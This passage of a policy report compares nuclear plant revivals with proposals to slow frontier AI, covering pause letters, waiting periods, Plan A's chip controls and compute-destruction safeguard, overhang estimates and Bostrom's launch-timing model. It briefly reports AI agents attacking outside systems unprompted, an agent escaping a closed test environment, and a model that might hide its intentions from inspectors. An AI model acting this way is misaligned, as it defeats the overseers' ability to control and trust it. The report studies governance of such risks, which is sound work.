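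The harder disagreement is whether solar power can replace reactors. Quiggin treated 4 GW of solar with storage as equivalent to 1 GW of nuclear, and on that basis China installs the equivalent of the two new reactors every week or so. Another reader objected that northern countries also need power through dark, windless weeks in winter, and cited a German study that projected 130 TWh of hydrogen storage by 2045. Quiggin thought hydroelectric dams were the best long-term storage for most places. His ratio is reasonable for yearly output in sunny places, but it does not show that solar can meet winter demand in northern countries. A shortage of firm power in winter would be a reason to want reactors, but it would not make them cheaper or quicker to build.

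The two sides mostly agree about what has happened but draw different predictions from it. The American experience after 2007 favors Quiggin's measure, because companies applied for licenses for 28 reactors and only two of them are working.

### If data-center demand fell

Demand could fall short if AI earns less than investors hope, chips become more efficient, or the companies generate their own power. The effects would differ greatly between plants.

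Most reactors already running would stay open, since they operated before the data centers arrived and the tax credit protects their income until 2032. Diablo Canyon depends on California's concern about blackouts and its climate targets, so data centers hardly affect its future. Owners would also keep finished upgrades, because removing a new turbine would not recover the money spent on it.

Palisades would probably continue through a slump in AI, because cooperatives buy its power and Holtec has already paid for most of the work. A serious technical fault or a refusal to extend the license would be a greater threat.

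Crane depends on Microsoft's contract. If Constellation's spending has followed its 2024 forecast, it will have spent about two-thirds of the $1.6 billion by the end of 2026. The remaining $550 million or so adds only about $8.50 per MWh to the price the plant needs, down from $25 at the start, so abandoning the project now would make much less sense than never starting it. Once the plant opens, the contract would keep it running even if the market price fell, unless Microsoft got out of the contract, whose terms are not public.

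Without the contract, Crane would sell into a weaker market than today's. PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania and a dozen other states, fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement in its auction for 2028–29, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). That is about eight times Crane's capacity, which suggests other buyers would want its power. But data centers are a major cause of the shortage, so a fall in their demand would also remove some of those buyers.

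Duane Arnold is more exposed than Crane. Its contract is five years longer, but the restart is more than two years away and much of the cost can probably still be avoided. Google and NextEra might both prefer to pay for an early exit, as the plant's previous customer did in 2020. If they kept to the contract until the reactor restarted, the plant would be about as safe as Crane.

V.C. Summer would probably stay unfinished, because its owners cited falling demand as one reason for abandoning it in 2017 and Brookfield has not yet committed to the project. The proposed AP1000s would be at similar risk. The small reactors would lose their main source of private money, although TerraPower's Wyoming plant also has federal funding and a local utility that wants to replace old coal plants.

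## Proposals to slow frontier AI and how fast a slowdown could be undone, 2023–2026

Progress in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is getting faster, whereas the reactors at Palisades and Three Mile Island had shut down before anyone tried to revive them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought that much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the work.

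A slowdown is a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI becomes more capable, and a pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops that progress. So far, an industry-wide slowdown has only been proposed, and companies have imposed only a few short delays on themselves. Revivals of other technologies are therefore only indirect evidence about how an AI slowdown might end.

### What people have proposed and done

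In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. No leading laboratory stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making stronger ones safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

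In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a more cautious letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to an early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

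That September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed companies could build it safely.

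Amodei proposed a US law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic has meanwhile delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wants time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January. The company has also paused model launches and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

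By its own account, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while in September because an agent had escaped from a closed test environment. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which its chief scientist had recommended in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). For a text of N pieces,

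perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

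The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to licensed data centers that each side could inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. They would gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, then stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Around 2040, if they were confident that AI systems were trustworthy, they would give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

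The plan lasts only about a decade, partly because its planners expect such a deal to weaken, as nuclear arms control did when the last treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. The planners also estimate that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could use them to train a dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years.

| Proposal or action | What it limits | For how long | Who could lift the limit |
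|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they imposed it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing yet | No period | No limit to lift |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days per model at first | Congress, by changing the law |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
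| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | Until developers show adequate safeguards | Not settled |
| Plan A | Capabilities of nearly all large-scale AI | About a decade | The US and China together, or either by breaking the deal |

### How much time the delays would gain

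Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can lose much of its lead without much postponing when somebody first builds a dangerous system. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

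Waiting periods would gain more time because they apply to each new model. Lifland's estimates assume that companies keep observing them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead examines a 15% cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

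| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
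| 15% cap from January 2027 | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | about a year |

These estimates are very uncertain, and they are not independent, since they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model. Still, a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic is giving up even six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a substantial sacrifice. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing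 a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

### What would stay ready for use

Constellation expects to spend about three years and $1.6 billion restarting its reactor at Three Mile Island. An AI company ending a slowdown would have much less to repair.

A company that slowed its frontier AI development would probably keep its chips running throughout. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of computing power used to improve capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. To end the slowdown, it would move the chips back to improving capabilities. It would lose some sales, a kind of restart cost, but it would not have to rebuild anything.

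Trained models are files, so they do not wear out or need maintenance. During a 14-day wait, the finished model is available, and only a company rule keeps researchers from using it. Published methods also remain available, as old energy patents were still useful decades later. Staff who had moved to safety research could return to their former work, at least after a short slowdown. After a long one, many would have left the field, as skilled workers did when American companies stopped building reactors. Old chips would also fall behind if nobody made new ones.

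The restart cost R is small for a short slowdown, so the restart threshold is low and a modest new need, such as a rival's advance, could end the slowdown.

The legal form of a slowdown could affect how fast it is undone more than the equipment does. Anthropic can end its own delay at any time, while lifting a legal limit normally takes longer. Belgium decided within a month of Russia's invasion of Ukraine to keep two reactors running, but took more than three years to repeal its nuclear phase-out law. A treaty gives less protection if one side is willing to break it secretly.

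The Unit 1 reactor will produce about as much power after its restart as it did before, but AI could advance faster after a slowdown than it did before one. This could happen because of overhang, the chips, methods or knowledge that accumulate during a slowdown and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

### The overhang in Plan A

Plan A would deliberately create a large overhang by holding back software while companies keep building chips. Its rationale is that adding computing power is a safer way to make AI more capable than using new methods. For instance, developers could run very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow.

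The research group Forethought calculated what would happen if the deal then broke down. Its *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* starts from the planners' own figures, in which the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2034 and then roughly 60% a year until 2040. Computing power would therefore grow about 126-fold by the start of 2033 and a further 79-fold by 2040. Forethought rounds both figures to 100, for a total increase of 10,000-fold.

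The planners also estimate that each tenfold rise in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold rise is two tenfold rises, and a 10,000-fold rise is four, so the explosion would run

5² = 25 times faster in 2033, and 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040.

If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. These times depend heavily on the fivefold estimate, as the table shows for the same growth in computing power.

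| Speed-up for each tenfold rise | Faster in 2033 by | Faster in 2040 by | Length in 2040 of a one-year explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 16 | 23 days |
| 3 times | 9 | 81 | 4.5 days |
| 5 times (Plan A's estimate) | 25 | 625 | 14 hours |

The 2040 figure of 625 also depends on growth after 2034, and the two ends of the planners' range for that growth would change it to about 240 or 1,600. The calculation assumes that whoever breaks the deal has the same share of the world's chips as the leading project would have had in 2030. It also assumes that the fivefold rule holds across a 10,000-fold increase, which nobody can test in advance. On the other hand, it leaves out the software overhang. Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms, including those too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned ones at once.

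How much this matters depends on the danger without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have been fatal, a faster one later could hardly be worse. But a chip shortage might have prevented any explosion in 2030, and then the plan would have created a new danger.

### Plan A's safeguard

Plan A proposes a safeguard against this problem called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted permission. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the deal, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centers.

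Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over or the cheating country could have copied its models elsewhere. That country might also have secretly disabled the permission system or sent troops to defend its data centers. If there were a third AI power, such as Europe, each power would have to rely on the others to punish some violations.

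Forethought worries most that the country harmed by a violation would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. China could expect to lose its own data centers if it destroyed America's, so the same fear would discourage it from enforcing the deal. China would also fall further behind. Plan A lets each country keep a reserve of chips out of the other's reach, and after mutual destruction China would have about a tenth of America's computing power, compared with more than half before. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Leaders change and public support for a slowdown may fade, so a later government might well refuse to accept such losses.

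This last objection is the most convincing because it does not depend on any forecast about AI. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, but few governments would likely accept that.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies already depended on. The drawback is that new methods are easier to steal or hide than chips. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

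### Overhang in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhang in the history of other technologies. It would appear as steady growth, a pause caused by an outside event such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because something the technology depended on had improved during the pause. He examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on cost and production and from 21 case studies of sudden progress.

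Heninger found only one close match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years. Even then it did not quite return to its earlier trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but technical difficulties caused those pauses. Heninger could not find good figures on the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition, the American ban of 1920 to 1933, but people drank less after it than before.

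Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with lasting restrictions, as happened with genetic engineering after scientists halted some experiments in 1974. Investors and talented staff go elsewhere. Demand also falls for the technology's inputs, which for AI include advanced chips, since AI is one of their main markets. He concludes that overhang after an AI pause is plausible, but that progress would more likely resume at its previous speed or more slowly.

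His survey is good evidence that not every pause leads to a jump. But few of the technologies in his data had a pause imposed from outside, which left few chances to see overhang, and none could speed up its own development as AI does. Energy patents after 1973 are a partial counterexample, if Popp is right that inventors turned to existing unused ideas as soon as prices rose.

Heninger's reasons also apply to some AI proposals better than others. A long ban on frontier AI would probably drive away investors and staff and reduce chip orders, as he expects. Plan A keeps chip production growing, so his point about falling demand does not apply to it. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short for much to build up or for many people to leave.

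## Needs that could end a slowdown of frontier AI

A slowdown of frontier AI would be easy to end, but someone would still need a reason to do it. The earlier revivals suggest four questions about any need that might provide that reason.

1. Would it require a model stronger than those already allowed? If not, people could meet the need without lifting the limit.
2. Could developers train such a model before the emergency passed? New reactors could not help in either of Europe's recent energy crises because they take too long to build.
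3. Who could lift the limit? Belgium's government decided to keep two reactors open much faster than parliament repealed the nuclear phase-out law.
4. Would the need last? Sales of COVID-19 vaccines collapsed once most people had some immunity.

No industry-wide slowdown of frontier AI has yet ended, so most claims about what could end one are judgements. The evidence covers narrower questions, such as what the models of 2026 can do, how long it takes to test a medicine and how people reacted to recent AI incidents.

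If training itself had stopped, developers would probably need months to train a new model. A finished model held back by a rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait could start work the same day. Who can lift a limit also depends more on the form of the slowdown than on the emergency.

### A pandemic

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on May 15, 2026. It is related to the virus that caused the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, but it has no approved vaccine. By November 29 the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

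By July 23, ten weeks after the declaration, a candidate vaccine designed for the virus was in its first human trial, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026). Arranging to test whether a vaccine worked took much longer. The efficacy trial began on October 26, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026), and at first it tested only Merck's existing Ebola vaccine. Participants received the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo on November 30. Meanwhile, the number of confirmed cases had risen above the roughly 7,200 that CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reported for mid-September. A stronger AI model might have shortened the first ten weeks or produced a better candidate, but it could have done little about most of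 the four months that followed. Similarly, in 2020 Moderna designed its vaccine in two days and spent most of the year testing and producing it.

Existing models can do some of the design work. A University of Cambridge team has run a human trial of a vaccine whose key component was designed entirely by AI, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The team hopes it will protect against all known human coronavirus variants and related bat viruses. In November 2026 OpenAI published laboratory results for small proteins designed with GPT-6.2 to attach to a chosen target, a first step towards some drugs. The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the main figures.

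| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound to the target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding regions for six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

GPT-6.2 had help with the new small proteins from specialized biology models, which supplied the amino acid sequences and chose the candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, one such model, reported a success rate of 19%. The two rates may not be directly comparable, since some targets are harder than others, but they suggest that a government in a hurry would not have to rely on the strongest general model.

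A stronger model would probably still help. On a computer test of protein design, OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. As this example shows, a company may already have a better, unreleased model when an emergency begins. A pandemic could therefore lead the company to release that model early, but it is a weaker reason to resume training. Drug companies could also train better specialized models during a slowdown that covered only general-purpose ones.

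Pandemics usually fade, and this one might also make people more afraid of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects that models may soon pose serious biological risks, and notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. If people suspected that someone had used an AI model to help make the virus, they would probably want tighter limits on AI.

### A wave of cyberattacks

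In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. That June, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

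Project Glasswing shows that a company can give defenders a restricted model without training a new one. During a wave of attacks, banks, hospitals and power companies outside such a program would demand access to the model, and the company could admit them within days. Wider access would make theft and misuse more likely without making frontier AI more capable.

Pressure to resume training would come if attackers had a better model than defenders were allowed to use, perhaps one they had stolen or one a foreign company had released. Defenders would then need newly trained models as well as access to existing ones. This need might well last, because each new generation of models could find flaws that the previous one had missed. All of this is judgement, since no such attack has yet tested a slowdown. The evidence from Mythos Preview points partly the other way, because Anthropic first responded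 to it by restricting the model.

### Disease and aging

About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day, mostly of disease and aging. That is more than fifty times the number killed by resistant infections in 2021. But like antibiotic resistance, these deaths never force a government to act on a particular day.

In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. If that remained true, a candidate that entered the process in 2027 would reach patients in 2034 or 2035, however quickly AI had designed it. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some experiments, such as toxicity tests. Regulators could do this during a slowdown too, so for the next few years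 patients may gain more from faster approval than from a stronger model.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, has made the most detailed argument against a long wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His basic model considers only the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching immediately is better than never launching when

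(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. In its general form, the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, with no change in its quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

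### How long to wait

In practice people can also choose to launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

and when the formula gives zero or less, the model recommends launching at once.

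If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year (r = 0.105), with m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Waiting one more year would lower it by about another 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die in that time. Since a launch would have had an 81% chance of success, the expected loss from those deaths roughly equals the gain in safety, and waiting any longer would lose more than it gains.

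The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, a short pause is often best, either because fast safety research soon makes the launch safe enough or because research is so slow that waiting brings people little in return for the years they lose. A long pause makes sense only when the initial risk is high and research is neither very fast nor very slow.

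Bostrom then adds that safety research should speed up once developers have the actual system to study. Extra time is therefore more useful just before launch than years earlier, and the best pause in this version often lasts months or a few years. He recommends developing the capability quickly, then slowing down before full deployment. A waiting period for finished models fits this advice better than Anthropic's postponement of pretraining. But Bostrom's model does not rule out long delays. Plan A would delay superintelligence by about ten years, which is close to the best wait in the worked case.

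Under the formula, the best wait in the worked case would fall from 9.4 years to 4.3 if the yearly death rate doubled permanently. A pandemic that raised deaths for a year or two should change the answer much less, because the drop to 4.3 years depends on the higher rate lasting until launch.

### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model gives no weight to future generations, although many living people care about them. Bostrom postponed that analysis to later work, and Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the current analysis first. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. His guess is plausible, and the basic model assumes the opposite. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority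 of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Other critics say Bostrom gives too little attention in his model to ways of extending life without superintelligence, such as ordinary medical research. He does consider a large drop in the death rate before launch, which lengthens the best pause, but he does not estimate how likely such a drop is. Critics also object that he treats death as the worst outcome, when life under a hostile AI or an AI-backed dictatorship might be worse. Another objection is that he assumes everyone would receive the new treatments.

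One reader tested how much neglecting future generations matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. In the worked case, this modest concern would roughly double the wait, from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Assuming that superintelligence adds only 20 years of life has a similar effect on the wait.

Bostrom replied to critics that he does not endorse this narrow view as the whole truth, and that governments in practice care much more about living citizens than distant generations. Whether or not the model is good ethics, if voters and politicians think mainly of people alive today, the pressure to end a slowdown will grow as long as they believe that AI could cure those people. That pressure would be strongest among the old and the sick, who have the least time to wait. But it would grow gradually, and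 nothing in the history of phage therapy suggests that a steady death toll overturns a rule quickly.

### Recession and public debt

Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data center construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is limited because much of the money is spent on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom, he puts the gain at about 0.6%. He calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

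These figures suggest that a slowdown would not by itself cause a deep recession. American GDP fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009, so even losing the whole 0.6% would be much milder. But investors might panic, and a fall in share prices could do more damage than the lost construction work. A slowdown that let companies keep building data centers, as Plan A does, would avoid part of this damage.

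In a recession with another cause, politicians would look for spending that creates jobs quickly. They could approve data centers without allowing anyone to train a stronger model. The gains from a stronger model would probably come too late, because firms take years to adopt new methods. American companies, for example, made most of their improvements in energy use after the oil shocks were over.

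Public debt is a better fit because it lasts. A government struggling to pay interest might see rapid growth from AI as the least painful way to manage its debt. Amodei thinks powerful AI could produce extremely fast growth and a larger tax base, but Furman's figures show little evidence of this yet. Amodei also warns that AI may cause lasting job losses, and suggests that governments pay to slow them. Voters who blamed AI for unemployment would be unlikely to support lifting the limit, whatever the state of the budget.

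### Food, energy and climate

A sudden food shortage would be a poor reason to resume training because it requires grain, fertilizer, transport and money within months. AI might help farmers breed better crops, but they would still have to test, multiply and plant the seed. An energy shortage would also be a poor reason because data centers use a lot of electricity. Amodei notes public hostility to data centers over energy prices and says AI companies should absorb the increases. In 2022 European governments responded to the loss of Russian gas mainly with plants and fuels they already had.

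Climate change will last long enough for stronger models to matter, for instance by helping researchers find better batteries. But people would still have to build the equipment, which can take years even with strong state support, as it did in France's nuclear program. Climate change seems unlikely to end a slowdown as an emergency, though it is hard to rule out over several decades.

### A dangerous AI outside the agreement

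If a country or company outside a slowdown agreement built an AI that could attack computer systems, design weapons or improve itself, the countries inside the agreement might want a stronger model to defend themselves. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously. This is the clearest case in which existing models might not be enough, because the agreement would keep the defenders' models weaker than the attacker's.

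Whether the parties still keeping the treaty could catch up with the outside AI in time depends on the overhang, meaning the chips and finished methods they hold in reserve. With a large overhang, they might train a stronger model quickly, but the outside AI could also advance very fast. If they had only a few weeks, cutting off its chips or electricity might be more useful than starting a training run. A violation would also remove the main reason for keeping the treaty, since each side accepted the limit on condition that the others did too.

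Fear of such an AI could be enough to end a slowdown. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own program before satellite photographs showed this was false. Governments could make the same mistake about a secret AI project, which is easier to hide than a missile base. Good inspections would therefore protect a slowdown from false alarms as well as from cheating.

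Military rivalry creates a similar need without any single emergency. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Leaders who believe this have a strong reason to resume development when a rival advances, and they have the power to do so. Lifland wants the United States to pause and seek a deal with China. If China seems determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing. But the rivalry would already have existed when the parties agreed to slow down, so it would count as a new need only if it grew worse.

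### Shocks that tighten limits

An AI disaster might instead make people want stricter limits. After the Fukushima accident, Germany reversed an extension of its reactors' operating lives that it had granted less than a year earlier. In the terms used earlier, an emergency raises B if AI could relieve it and W if AI caused it. A cyberattack could raise both if the attackers and defenders used similar models.

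The incidents of 2026 mostly led to tighter limits. Amodei had previously supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, but after the release of Mythos Preview he called for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. His later call for a slowdown and OpenAI's brief halt to some of its own work both followed incidents with OpenAI's agents. These were all steps toward tighter limits, but they were proposals and short delays, so they are weak evidence of what legislators would do after a disaster with many deaths.

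A temporary pause could also become permanent. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett gave a personal estimate of 10% to 50% for the chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He argued that governments could pass an open-ended ban, keep extending a temporary one, or write rules too strict for anyone to meet. He cites Germany's closure of its oldest reactors after Fukushima, which was supposed to last three months but became permanent.

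Barnett thinks regulators would naturally keep extending a pause, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe. A dangerous model might hide its intentions even from careful inspectors. Overhang would make the problem worse, since the longer a pause lasted, the more regulators would have to fear sudden progress when it ended. OpenAI's proposed limits, which developers could pass only by showing adequate safeguards, are more likely to be prolonged in this way than Anthropic's 14-day wait, which ends automatically.

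Bostrom writes that a pause could also drag on if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because they may prefer to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one body controlled the timing.

Some past moratoriums ended quickly, while others led to lasting restrictions. Barnett counts the 1974 halt to some genetic experiments among those that ended quickly, whereas Jeffrey Heninger says it led to lasting restrictions. Both are partly right, because the research resumed under new safety rules. Barnett's main example of a moratorium that became permanent is the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which led to the treaty of 1963. But military rivalry ended that halt before the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed.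 The treaty then restored a narrower ban that still allowed underground tests.

Barnett doubts that governments could sustain an indefinite pause for decades without extremely intrusive global enforcement. Training a given model becomes cheaper over time, and a country that broke the pause could become very rich, much as tax havens profit from undercutting other countries. Cheating may therefore end a long slowdown more easily than agreement would.

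### Ranking the needs

The ranking reflects how well each need fits the four questions, not how likely the need is to arise. Disease and aging rank above cyberattacks because stronger models would help more with them, although an attack would create more sudden pressure. In the table, E marks an answer based mainly on evidence and J one based mainly on judgement.

| Rank | Need | Stronger model required? | Ready in time? | Who could lift the limit? | Would the need last? |
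|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous AI outside the agreement | Probably (J) | Perhaps, with chips and methods in reserve (J) | Either side of a treaty, by leaving it (J) | Until someone stopped the AI (J) |
| 2 | Worsening military rivalry | Yes, to gain or keep a lead (J) | Probably, since there is no fixed deadline (J) | The rival governments themselves (J) | Probably for many years (J) |
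| 3 | Disease and aging | For the largest gains (J) | Yes, but approval now adds seven to eight years (E) | Legislators or companies, with no date forcing them to act (J) | Yes (E) |
| 4 | Cyberattacks | Only if attackers had a better model (J) | At once if a finished model was being held back (E) | The company, for wider access (E) | Probably (J) |
| 5 | Recession or public debt | For faster growth, but not for construction jobs (J) | Too late for most recessions (J) | Mainly legislators (J) | Debt yes, recession usually not (E) |
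| 6 | Pandemic | For some of the design work (J) | Only if it was nearly finished (J) | The company or a regulator (J) | Usually not (E) |
| 7 | Food, energy or climate emergency | Rarely (J) | Not for a food or energy shortage (J) | Mainly legislators (J) | Only climate change (E) |

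## Emergency exceptions and rules for resuming

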